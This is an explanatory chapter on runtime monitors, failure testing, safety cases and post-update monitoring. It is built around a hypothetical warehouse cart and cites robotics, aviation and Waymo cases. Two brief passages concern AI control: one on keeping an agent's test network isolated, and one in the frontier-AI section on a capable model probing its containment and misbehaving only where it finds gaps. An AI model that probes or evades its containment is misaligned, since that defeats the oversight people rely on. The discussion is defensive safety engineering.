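A monitor of tool calls relies on assumptions about the agent's environment. ContrAgent makes some of these explicit by dividing each rule into an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. For example, in a rule about refunds, the assumption is that another service supplies the correct authorised limit, and the guarantee is that the agent's refunds stay within it. The monitor can then distinguish a failure of the environment from a violation by the agent.

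Isolation from the internet is often an assumption of this kind. Suppose testers ask an agent to attack a simulated company network and tell it that nothing it does can reach a real machine. If a configuration error has left the environment connected to the internet, the agent could break into a real system even though every call obeys the written rules. Isolation is an invariant of such a test, but the testers only assumed it held, as the cart's designers assumed a dry track.

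A monitor for isolation could try to reach an outside address from within the test environment before each run, and stop the run if the attempt succeeded or if any outgoing connection appeared later. Neither check would require assessing what the agent believes about its surroundings. The monitor would have to watch the network itself, because a single tool call that runs code can open many connections that do not appear in the trace as separate calls.

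Blocking every outgoing connection at the network by default, and having the monitor regularly test that the block still works, is safer than stopping a run after a connection appears. Stopping the run can limit the damage but cannot undo what the agent has already sent.

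## Testing the monitor and measuring its errors

A monitor can fail to raise an alarm before a violation, or raise one when nothing is wrong. Engineers measure both errors by running the system many times, usually in simulation, and comparing the alarms with what happened.

| Measurement | Meaning for the cart |
|---|---|
| Missed violations | Share of dangerous runs in which no alarm came in time |
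| False alarms | Share of harmless runs with an alarm, or false alarms per hour |
| Warning time | Time from the alarm to the moment the cart would break the limit |
| Delay | Time from the first reading that justified an alarm to full brake force |
| Cost of interventions | Lost time, worn brakes and shifted loads |

Whether late alarms count as detections makes a large difference to a monitor's score. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) counts a failed run as detected if the monitor raises an alarm at any point, even after the failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) also reports a stricter score, which counts only alarms raised by the time of the failure. Late alarms are common. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* reports that on one set of unfamiliar tasks, a SAFE-type detector raised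 its alarms on average 27% of a run's length after the failure began.

Even the stricter score can count an alarm that comes too late for the brakes to keep the cart within the limit. In the run from the first section, the safe-set alarm at 0.4 s came about 0.6 s before the cart broke the limit, but by then the brakes could no longer prevent this. The engineer should count an alarm as timely only if the brakes can still keep the cart within the limit, which at 6 m/s requires a gap of at least 5 m.

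### Scoring runs instead of readings

Suppose an engineer tests a monitor on 100 runs of 20 seconds each, with ten checks a second, for a total of 20,000 checks. Five runs end in a violation, each after four dangerous readings, so the monitor should raise an alarm on 20 checks. A monitor that never raises an alarm is right on the other 19,980 checks, or 99.9%, but misses every violation.

A score per check also understates how often false alarms interrupt harmless runs. If a monitor wrongly raises an alarm on 0.1% of checks, each run has 200 checks, and the errors are independent, the monitor interrupts 18% of harmless runs. Labels for single time steps are still useful for measuring delay. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses them to mark when a robot stops making progress, which is the point from which delay can be measured.

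When a system runs for a long time, false alarms are easier to judge per hour than per check. Ten checks a second make 36,000 checks an hour, so a monitor with one false alarm in 100,000 checks stops the system about once every 2.8 hours. In a warehouse with 100 such carts, a false alarm would stop one of them about every 100 seconds. Limiting each cart to one false stop in 1,000 hours would require no more than one false alarm in 36 million checks.

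The engineer could require two alarms in a row before the cart brakes. If errors were independent, this would almost eliminate false stops, but glare that spoils one reading will probably spoil the next. The extra check also takes 0.1 s, during which the cart travels 0.6 m at 6 m/s.

Monitors with a statistical guarantee involve a similar trade-off. The betting monitor described earlier limits false alarms to 5% per run, so a fleet that makes 100 runs a day could have five false alarms a day. Cao and colleagues note that an engineer can divide the 5% among all the runs. Each of the 100 runs then gets 0.05%, and the stake must reach 2,000 instead of 20 to raise an alarm. If the stake grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, an alarm takes 42 steps instead of 17.

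### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a system completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the probability of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. An engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. In general, after *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. One failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

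Only the dangerous runs show how often the monitor misses violations. If the cart would have broken the limit in 20 of the 3,000 runs, a monitor that caught all 20 may still miss up to 14% of such cases. The trials must also be independent and typical of real use. Three thousand runs on one dry track in the same light provide much less evidence than the formula implies.

Aviation requires that the worst failures occur no more than once in a billion hours, a rate that testing alone cannot establish. Demonstrating it would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. If the developer retrains the network after a year, the earlier test hours may no longer apply to the new system. Engineers therefore search for failures deliberately.

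### Falsification

Falsification is a search for a simulated run that violates a requirement. It uses robustness, the number that is negative when a run breaks an STL formula, as a guide. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, explain the method with a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds:

1. An optimiser chooses seven accelerator positions and three brake positions, spread over 50 seconds.
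2. The simulator calculates the car's speed.
3. An STL monitor calculates the robustness, which is 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 seconds.
4. The optimiser uses this result to choose new positions, and the cycle repeats until the robustness is negative.

The robustness is 0.42, a near miss, when the accelerator is fully down at the first three points and released afterwards. It is −0.21 when the accelerator stays fully down. The second run is a counterexample, and anyone with the simulator can replay it.

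To test a monitor in the same way, the engineer searches for a run that violates a rule about the monitor itself, such as "whenever the cart leaves the safe set, an alarm has sounded at least 0.2 s earlier". A counterexample to this rule is a run in which the alarm came too late or not at all.

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest annual contest between falsification tools, in which eight tools took part. Each tool searched ten times for a violation of each requirement it attempted, with at most 1,500 simulations per search. The organisers checked the counterexamples independently where their software allowed. The table gives the number of successful searches and, in brackets, the average number of simulations they took.

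| Method | Car stays below a speed of 120 for 20 s | Car with low engine speed stays below 50 for 8 s | Neural network holds a magnet near its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (472) | 4 of 10 (358) |
| ForeSee, which searches the parts of the formula separately | 8 of 10 (473) | 10 of 10 (252) | 5 of 10 (809) |
| CRLFal, which uses reinforcement learning | 10 of 10 (31) | 10 of 10 (53) | No result |
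| GLLMPro, which asks GPT-5 for inputs | 10 of 10 (1) | 9 of 10 (317) | 10 of 10 (170) |

The organisers did not name a winner, because no tool was best on every requirement and many attempted only some of them. The first column shows how weak random testing can be. By the 3/*n* rule, 15,000 random simulations without a violation support a violation rate below 0.02%, yet any driver who keeps the accelerator down violates the requirement.

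The language model needed only one simulation because it could use information about what an accelerator does. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested this explanation with a small model, GPT-5 nano. When they gave it only numbered inputs, it needed 25 simulations on average and failed in one of ten searches. When the prompt named the signals and stated the requirement, it needed an average of 1.4 simulations. Their full method, with the larger GPT-5 mini, ranked first or joint first on 14 of 21 requirements against the tools from the 2025 contest. It found no violations of four others within its limit of 100 simulations per search.

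A search that finds no violation does not prove that a system is safe. In the 2026 contest, no tool found a violation by a neural network that controls a steam condenser. One tool, Part-X, also estimates what share of all inputs would cause a violation, and for one version of this problem the upper 95% limit of that estimate was zero. But Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list a 2025 result in which FReaK, a tool that was not in the 2026 contest, found a violation in every search, after 45 simulations on average.

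### Fault injection

An optimiser that controls only the accelerator and brakes cannot discover what happens when a sensor freezes. In fault injection, engineers cause such failures on purpose and record how the monitor and the backup controller respond. These are some tests for the cart at 6 m/s:

| Injected fault | The system passes if |
|---|---|
| The distance reading freezes at 8 m | Full braking starts within 0.5 s, before the true gap falls below 5 m |
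| The distance sensor reads 0.3 m too high | The cart still stops at least 0.5 m from the obstacle |
| Readings arrive 0.1 s late | The cart keeps the limit even if the network commands full acceleration |
| The monitor's program stops | A separate timer notices and applies the brakes |
| The brakes deliver 3 m/s² instead of 4 m/s² | The model monitor raises an alarm after one cycle of braking |

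The network's behaviour during the test can hide a timing fault. Suppose the gap is 6.86 m, so the mechanism allows any command for one more cycle. If the network holds 6 m/s, the next reading is 5.66 m, which leaves 0.66 m to spare. A delay of 0.1 s uses only 0.6 m of that, so the cart passes the test. If the network accelerates fully, there is no distance to spare and any delay breaks the limit. Engineers should therefore combine each timing fault with the worst command the network could give, and start the fault at many different moments.

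Tests also need runs without faults, to count false alarms. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) uses three control systems, each with one undisturbed setting and two disturbances at three strengths. It compares the monitors on the same 50 runs per setting. Any alarm in an undisturbed run is false. For the disturbed runs, the study measures how many readings pass before half the runs have produced an alarm. It also calculates which runs break the monitored condition. This matters because an injected fault may not break the condition, in which case the lack of an alarm is not a missed violation.

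### Simulating rare events

Some failures need a rare event that ordinary simulation almost never produces. Importance sampling simulates that event more often, then corrects the estimated failure rate to account for the change. Suppose a brake fault occurs in one run in 10,000. The engineer simulates 10,000 runs with the fault in one run in ten, and 50 of the 1,000 faulty runs end in a crash. The fault was 1,000 times too common, so each crash is given a weight of 1/1,000. The estimated rate is 0.05 crashes in 10,000 runs, or one in 200,000. Ordinary simulation would need about 200,000 runs to produce one crash.

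Another method, splitting, starts many new runs from near misses. Suppose one run in 100 comes within 1 m of leaving the safe set. If one in 100 of the new runs started from those states leaves the safe set, the overall rate is one in 10,000.

Both estimates depend on the simulator. Importance sampling also requires the true frequency of the brake fault, and neither method can find a kind of failure that the simulator leaves out. But without such methods, a monitor that learns from simulated runs may never encounter the rare cases. Skurka and colleagues built a test problem with parts that runs almost never enter. A monitor with a single estimate for each probability had learned from very few examples in those parts, so it rated some high-risk runs there as low-risk.

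### Four monitors on the same robot runs

A monitor that detects failures well may still not be worth acting on. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tested this in simulation with two robot models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which move objects according to written instructions. They recorded 1,562 runs, of which 262 failed, and applied four kinds of monitor:

- a counter of the time since the arm last moved noticeably
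- a measure of how abruptly the commands change
- a measure of how much several sampled commands disagree, for π0.5 only
- a detector of the SAFE type, trained on the internal signals of OpenVLA-OFT

They also saved the complete simulation state every eight or ten steps. Later they restored these states and let the robot continue, either directly or after a fixed recovery movement such as releasing the object and backing away. They simulated 128,340 continuations in total.

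In the main test, OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 of 481 runs. Only 14 of those 66 runs contained a saved state from which continuing would probably have succeeded. Allowing the recovery movement as well raised the number to 34, but the last such state typically came at step 64 of 220. In failed runs, the movement counter raised its alarms at step 133 on average, so most alarms came too late for a rescue.

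A late alarm can still save time if the robot stops and starts again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set the cost of one reset at 1 and the cost of a typical successful run at 0.1. Their figures for the movement counter imply the following for 1,000 runs:

| | Number of runs | Effect per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures stopped early | 121 of 137 | Saves 0.09 | Saves 11 |
| False alarms | 63 of 863 | Costs 1.24 | Costs 78 |

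The monitor loses about seven times as much as it saves. To break even, it would have to interrupt no more than about 1% of successful runs, down from 7.25%. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would break even only with a false-alarm rate of about 3% or less.

None of the four kinds of monitor reliably lowered costs in the two main tests. Across all the test sets, five of the usual scores for detection and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but the cost calculation favoured them in none of 15. The SAFE-type detector did lower costs in three of six tests on deliberately weakened robot models, which failed more often.

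These figures don't include harm. Every failure in the study was a robot running out of time, so stopping it early saved only a little time. If each detected failure had also prevented damage equivalent to one reset, the movement counter would have saved 132 and lost 78. The study is therefore good evidence about the efficiency of robots that can safely try again, but weak evidence about emergency braking.

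Results from one task may not carry over to another. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) compared six detectors on six tasks with real robots, using about 80 runs for each robot model and task. One detector, which measures whether successive plans agree, scored 0.98 (where 1 is perfect) on a task with cups but 0.18 on a task with a drawer, with the same robot model. *FailBench* (2026) criticises many existing tests for covering only one robot, one family of tasks and one definition of failure.

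### How an evaluation can mislead

If an engineer adjusts a monitor's threshold on the test runs, its score on those runs will overstate how well it works. If 20 versions of a monitor each miss 20% of violations, there is about a 90% chance that at least one version catches all the violations in ten dangerous test runs by luck. Testing on separate data reveals such problems. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used one set of runs to choose thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate, but the SAFE-type detector then raised false alarms in 26.5% of new successful runs.

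A test set can also contain a far higher proportion of failures than real operation. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) properly separates its 19 calibration runs per task from its test runs. Across all tasks, 320 test runs failed and 80 succeeded. With this mixture, if a monitor caught 90% of failures and raised false alarms in 5% of successes, 99% of its alarms would be correct. If only one run in 1,000 failed in service, about 2% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

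Some monitors score well by detecting the wrong thing. In the *RESCUE* study, every failed run lasted until the 220-step limit, so a monitor that measured only run length separated failures from successes perfectly. When the researchers scored only the early part of each run, the movement counter's score fell from 0.979 to 0.637, where guessing would score 0.5.

A slow detector can still score well in a test on recorded runs, because the recording pauses while the detector calculates. Seligmann and colleagues used recorded runs to test the three of their six detectors that were too slow to use on a moving robot.

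Simulation cannot expose a wrong assumption that the simulator shares with the monitor. If both use a braking rate of 4 m/s², the cart may keep its distance in every simulated run, but the real cart can still hit the obstacle on a wet track, where it brakes less sharply. To look for such errors, the engineer can let the falsification tool vary the braking rate as well as the commands, and compare the simulator with measurements from the real cart.

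Shared faults can make two safeguards much less reliable together than we would expect from their separate scores. Suppose the network and the monitor each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If their errors are independent, they both miss one obstacle in a million. But if a tenth of the network's misses come from fog that also blinds the monitor, they both miss about one in 10,000. Tests should therefore include faults in everything the two have in common, such as the power supply, the clock and the air in front of the sensors.

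Finally, a test that takes its definition of a violation from the monitor's own formula cannot show that the formula is wrong. The cart's 0.5 m limit allows for loads that stick out by 0.1 m. If the cart starts carrying loads that stick out by 0.6 m, it can obey the limit and still push a load into the workbench, and the test would record no violation. To find such cases, engineers need a record of harm that does not depend on the formula, such as data from a contact switch on the workbench or reports from workers.

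## Arguing safety in a safety case and keeping it valid in service

The cart's engineers now have a proof, test results, sensor data and a list of assumptions, but someone still has to decide whether people can work next to the cart. A safety case sets out the reasoning behind that decision as a structured argument backed by evidence. In many industries, reviewing and accepting such a case is a key part of approving a system.

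### Claims, arguments and evidence

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) describes an argument as a series of connected claims that together support an overall claim. Each claim needs support from further claims or, at the lowest level, from evidence. A Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) diagram shows the argument as a tree, with shapes and letters to distinguish the kinds of element. Witulski et al. (2016), who apply the notation to spacecraft electronics, explain six of these kinds.

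| Element | Meaning | Example for the cart |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | A moving cart stays at least 0.5 m from the workbench |
| Strategy | The reasoning that links a claim to its subclaims | Deal with each hazard in turn |
| Solution | Evidence | The inductive proof |
| Context | Background information | The cart runs indoors at up to 6 m/s |
| Assumption | A claim that nobody has backed with evidence | The workbench does not move |
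| Justification | The reason for a choice | Why the limit is 0.5 m |

A skeleton case for the cart might look like this:

| Claim | Support | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The cart is acceptably safe for carrying loads to the workbench | Claims 2, 3 and 4 | The cart runs only on the dry indoor track |
| 2. A moving cart stays at least 0.5 m from the workbench | Claims 2.1 to 2.4 | None beyond those below |
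| 2.1. A cart that follows the gap rule keeps this distance | Inductive proof | The brakes deliver 4 m/s², the workbench stands still, and the mechanism checks every 0.2 s |
| 2.2. The monitor's code applies the gap rule | Proof that the code matches the specification | The compiler is correct |
| 2.3. The monitor and brakes respond in time | Fault-injection tests | The tests include the longest delays |
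| 2.4. Distance readings are within 0.3 m of the truth | Maker's guarantee and calibration data | The sensor is clean and undamaged |
| 3. The cart stands still while the loading gate is open | Tests of the gate switch and brakes | Nobody can reach the cart while the gate is closed |
| 4. The analysis covers every serious hazard, and 0.5 m is enough | Hazard analysis, measurements of loads and reach | Loads stick out by at most 0.1 m |

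The proof supports only claim 2.1. An engineer who cited it directly for claim 2 would be assuming that the code, the brakes and the sensor behave as the proof requires. The GSN standard warns against such "leaps of faith".

The table also shows how a change in one place affects another. Because of the 0.3 m sensor error in claim 2.4, the gap rule must require 7.16 m at 6 m/s instead of 6.86 m. Fitting a cheaper sensor with a 0.5 m error would mean changing the rule again. The neural network does not appear in the argument because the mechanism can override any command it gives.

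### The Nimrod case and the charge of one-sidedness

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors had called the aircraft safe in a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, told the nuclear industry in a speech that the case had missed obvious risks. He blamed a culture of "paper safety", in which documents were long and obscure, the people who operated the aircraft had little input, and audits checked only the process (Haddon-Cave, 2017).

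According to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, many people assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case then became a box-ticking exercise. Treating a year without a collision as proof that the cart's 0.5 m limit was right would be the same mistake.

Nancy Leveson, co-author of the *STPA Handbook*, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage this mistake. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't, a pattern psychologists call confirmation bias. In hazard analysis, the engineer instead looks for ways the system could cause harm.

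Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections to safety cases, such as the belief that engineers write them only at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. In a review of Leveson's paper, Wilkinson thinks it relies too heavily on the Nimrod but agrees that there is little rigorous evidence on whether safety cases work. Major accidents are rare, and it is hard to show that a document prevented one.

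The Nimrod's safety case was approved despite being bad, but we cannot infer from this whether aircraft are safer with or without safety cases. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping them but renaming them "Risk Cases", so that the people writing them would start from what could go wrong.

### Recording and answering doubts

Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and assessing safety cases, includes searching for objections to them. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) set the goal of "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no overlooked or unresolved doubt would change the conclusion. They assess a case by its logic, the probability of its claims, its response to challenges and the risks that remain.

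An objection in this method is called a defeater. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024), a reviewer can attach one to any part of the argument, even if it is only a vague suspicion. Until someone resolves it, the software marks that part as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim, so the team cannot treat the case as complete.

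| Defeater | What the investigation finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The proof assumes that the brakes respond instantly | Readings are 0.05 s old and the brakes take 0.15 s to respond | Sustained: the required gap at 6 m/s rises from 7.16 m to 9.14 m |
| Sunlight through the window could disturb the distance sensor | Errors stay below 0.3 m in direct sunlight | Refuted |
| Full braking could scuff a load's packaging | It sometimes does, with no effect on the contents | Accepted as a residual risk |

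A sustained defeater forces the team to change the argument and perhaps the machine, such as by adding a runtime monitor that detects the dangerous condition. A refuted defeater stays in the file so that later reviewers can see the answer and challenge it with defeaters of their own. For example, if the engineers tested the sensor only in winter, a reviewer can object that summer sunlight is stronger, which reopens the question of sunlight.

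Some engineers prefer to build the whole safety case by eliminative argumentation, in which they list the reasons the top claim could be false and then refute each one. This reduces the temptation to collect only favourable evidence, but the conclusion may still be wrong if the list is incomplete.

The software tracks which claims are in doubt, while people decide whether an objection matters and whether the response to it is good enough. A team as complacent as the one behind the Nimrod safety case could treat defeaters as another box-ticking exercise. The method will therefore probably work best when the people raising doubts do not report to those who want the system approved.

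### Combining a proof with a test result

Tests can show roughly how often the cart's network gives a dangerous command. A proof can show that the monitor never misses one, but only if the proof and its specification are correct. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to combine these two kinds of evidence.

Their work began with Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. It was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000, where a demand is an occasion when the reactor needs shutting down. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

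If both systems were complex, an engineer could not just multiply their failure rates, because shared difficulties, like the fog in the previous section, can make both fail together. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking a different question about the backup: how likely is it to contain any fault that could ever make it fail? They call a channel without such a fault "perfect". Let *p* be the probability that the main channel fails on a given demand, and *q* the probability that the backup is imperfect. Then

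probability that the system fails on a demand ≤ *p* × *q*

The system fails only if both channels fail, and a perfect backup never fails, so a system failure requires the main channel to fail and the backup to be imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the worst-case assumption that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main channel does. Whether the backup contains a fault was settled when it was built, so this does not change the probability that the main channel fails on a given demand. The probability that the main channel fails can therefore be multiplied by the probability that the backup is imperfect.

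In their example, *p* is one in 1,000 and *q* is one in 100, so their product is one in 100,000. They add another one in 100,000 for causes that affect both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement, for a total of about two in 100,000. If both *p* and *q* fell to one in 10,000, their product would be one in 100 million, but the shared causes would keep the total at about one in 100,000.

A similar bound applies to a monitor that watches a controller continuously. Suppose the cart's network would break the distance limit once in 1,000 hours without protection, and the engineers estimate a 1% probability that the monitor is imperfect. The bound is then one failure in 100,000 hours. If causes that defeat both the network and the monitor, such as an undetected wet track, would lead to a failure once in 20,000 hours, the total is about one in 17,000 hours. A much better proof of the monitor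 could improve this only to about one in 20,000, so the engineers should address the wet track first.

The 1% is the degree of belief that the monitor's design is imperfect, not the share of dangerous commands it misses. If 100 carts use the same monitor, any imperfection in the design is present in all of them. The fleet therefore has a 99% chance of no failures from this cause and a 1% chance of as many as one every ten hours.

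### When the multiplication fails

The simple product also requires the assessor's beliefs about *p* and *q* to be independent. In a paper on nearly perfect backup channels, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) treat this as a remaining difficulty. Suppose the same team built both channels and the assessor is unsure how competent that team is. If the team is good, *p* is 0.0002 and *q* is 0.002. If it is poor, *p* is 0.0018 and *q* is 0.018. If the assessor considers the two cases equally likely, the averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the probability of failure is 1.64 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100,000.

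Later work by Littlewood and Povyakalo gives a rule that does not require independent beliefs. Under this rule, the assessor multiplies the claims and adds the doubts. An assessor who is 95% confident that *p* is below one in 10,000, and 90% confident that *q* is too, can be at least 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million.

A more basic problem arises when the monitor checks the wrong condition. In 1997 the crew of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, was trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor reset part of the electronics, as designed, and this blanked the main cockpit displays.

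An Airbus A340 had the opposite problem in 2005, when a warning failed to reach the crew. Two of its engines stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that moved fuel between tanks could not send its commands. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the aircraft's systems discarded its warning unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have given a much earlier alarm.

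They conclude that "perfection" can describe how a monitor applies its condition, but not how well that condition matches the danger, because the match is better in some situations than in others. For the cart, the engineers can claim that the code applies the gap rule perfectly, but they cannot claim perfection for the assumed braking rate of 4 m/s².

False alarms need a separate calculation because the main channel cannot compensate for them. If an alarm only makes the crew run through a checklist, a modest claim about the monitor is enough. On Flight 903, a false alarm removed the instruments in an emergency, and Littlewood and Rushby think such a monitor was probably the wrong design.

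### What standards ask of AI systems

Four documents on the safety of AI differ in scope. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, covers a single machine-learning component. UL 4600, an American standard, covers a whole autonomous product. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued guidance on machine learning in aviation.

| Document | Status | What it asks for | Monitoring in operation |
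|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Voluntary guidance, published in 2021 | Evidence on requirements, data, training, testing and deployment, with a GSN pattern for each stage | Checks on inputs and assumptions, and a log of erroneous behaviour |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard, third edition in 2023 | A safety case for the whole product and an independent assessment | Safety indicators tied to claims, with results from the field fed back into the case |
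| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, a preliminary form of standard | An argument that the AI meets its safety requirements, alongside existing car safety standards | Measures to find and deal with new risks after release |
| EASA guidance | Second issue in 2024, followed by a formal proposal for consultation in November 2025 | Safety assessment, assurance of the learning process and explainability | Monitoring of inputs and outputs to reduce the remaining risk |

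The EASA guidance comes closest to the approach used for the cart. As Schirmer and colleagues explain, it treats monitoring as necessary because other measures cannot fully assure a machine-learning component. They compare this with the recovery function in ASTM F3269 and note that the aviation documents describe what a monitor must achieve but not how to build one.

The cart's developer could use the documents together, following AMLAS for the network and UL 4600 for the complete cart. UL 4600 sets no minimum score for a product, so the developer still has to argue that the cart is safe enough. Evidence about training data would matter less for the cart than for a car that detects pedestrians only with a neural network, because the cart's gap rule does not depend on what its network has learned.

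### Safety cases at frontier AI laboratories

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have begun to adopt the same idea. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use safety cases to make their own decisions and to satisfy regulators. Each case would have a scope, objectives, arguments and evidence.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models behave in more complex ways at each new level of capability.

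OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes safeguards for each stage, from isolated environments during research to protection against misuse after release. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

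Some of these measures are close to invariants. A monitor can check whether a training environment has an outside connection, and a test can show whether output stops within 35 seconds. Those 35 seconds are like the cart's stopping distance, because the developer has to show that nothing the model does in that time can cause serious harm. This is much easier to argue if the environment is isolated.

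The main claim is harder to reduce to such conditions because nobody can write a formula for "this model will not help someone do serious harm". The evidence has to come from tests of the model's behaviour, monitors with known error rates and staff procedures. The cart's safety case can leave out the network's intentions and abilities because the brakes can override any command, but a frontier model's case can leave out the model's intentions and abilities only for harms that the containment reliably prevents.

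Multiplying the probabilities, as Littlewood and Rushby do, is also risky here because it assumes that a fault in the backup does not make the main channel more likely to fail. A capable model might look for gaps in its containment and misbehave only when it finds one. In the worst case, the probability of failure is then the probability that the containment is imperfect. With the earlier figures, that is one in 100 instead of one in 100,000. OpenAI has its strongest models continually test the containment, which should reveal some gaps before they matter. But if the monitor is itself a language model, a claim that it is perfect is not credible.

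### Safety performance indicators

A safety case that was sound at approval can become wrong as brakes wear, loads change and developers update the software. Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking a monitor's conditions directly from the claims and assumptions of the safety case. UL 4600 similarly uses safety performance indicators to monitor the case itself. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold that shows when a claim may no longer hold.

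| Claim about the cart | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes deliver 4 m/s² | Deceleration during each full stop | Any stop below 4 m/s² |
| Distance readings are within 0.3 m of the truth | Error when the cart passes a marker at a known distance | Any error above 0.3 m |
| The network needs correcting at most once in 1,000 hours | Number of interventions by the mechanism | Five in 1,000 hours |
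| A limit of 0.5 m is enough | Signals from a contact switch on the workbench | Any contact |

The threshold of five interventions allows for chance. If the true rate were one in 1,000 hours, five or more would occur in only about 0.4% of 1,000-hour periods. Interventions happen far more often than collisions, so they can reveal a problem while the cart is still keeping its distance.

Different events call for different responses:

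- If the mechanism corrects the network and the cart keeps its distance, the engineers save the trace, add it to their tests and count the intervention.
- If an assumption fails, they restrict the cart at once. When the brakes deliver only 3 m/s², for example, the mechanism can switch to a gap rule based on that rate until somebody repairs them.
- If the cart breaks the 0.5 m limit, at least one of the claims or assumptions behind it is false. They stop every cart with the same design until they know which one.
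- If the cart causes harm without breaking any invariant, they return to the hazard analysis.

In the last three cases, the event also becomes a defeater in the safety case, and the team has to resolve that defeater before it can consider the safety case complete again.

Some of this can be automated with a dynamic assurance case, in which software links the claims to operational data and updates their status as new data arrives. This requires a machine-readable argument. The German research institute fortiss has published a machine-readable version of GSN, including defeaters that can challenge any element. A program could then find every claim that depends on a failed brake test, but it could not detect a hazard that nobody had included, such as loads that stick out further than before.

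### What to check again after a model update

Zheng and colleagues recommend versioning an AI component's specifications and revising them together with the model, its training data, its operating conditions and the evidence from use. When the developer replaces the cart's network, only some of the evidence remains valid.

| Evidence | Still valid with a new network? |
|---|---|
| Proof of the gap rule | Yes, because it covers every possible command |
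| Proof of the monitor's code | Yes, if the code and its inputs are unchanged |
| Brake and distance-sensor tests | Yes, if the hardware is unchanged |
| Proofs about the network's own weights | No |
| Rate of interventions | No |
| Error limits for a camera network | No, if the update changes that network |
| Falsification results for the complete cart | No, but the old counterexamples are useful tests |

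Even when the proofs still hold, a new network can make the cart less safe overall, because *p* rises if the network relies on emergency braking more often. The developer can run the new version on a few carts and compare its intervention rate with the old version's before updating the rest.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

A recall by the robotaxi company Waymo shows how an update can break a rule that the developer did not intend to change. Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, and wait until these signals are off. This could be written as the invariant "whenever the car has stopped for a school bus with active signals, it stays stopped until the signals are off".

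According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus moved on too early. Waymo had designed the cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses, and this feature had existed for some time without causing the problem. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, some cars drove on to clear the road because their software determined that they were in the bus's way.

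| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the new release widely |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then passes it, the first known case |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 17 October | The regulator opens a preliminary evaluation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides on a fix outside the normal release schedule |
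| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

The cars received 12 traffic citations for this behaviour, and no collisions resulted. Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first case within about a week of the wide release, which is a good result for an indicator. But Waymo took 38 days to decide on a fix and another 18 to finish installing it.

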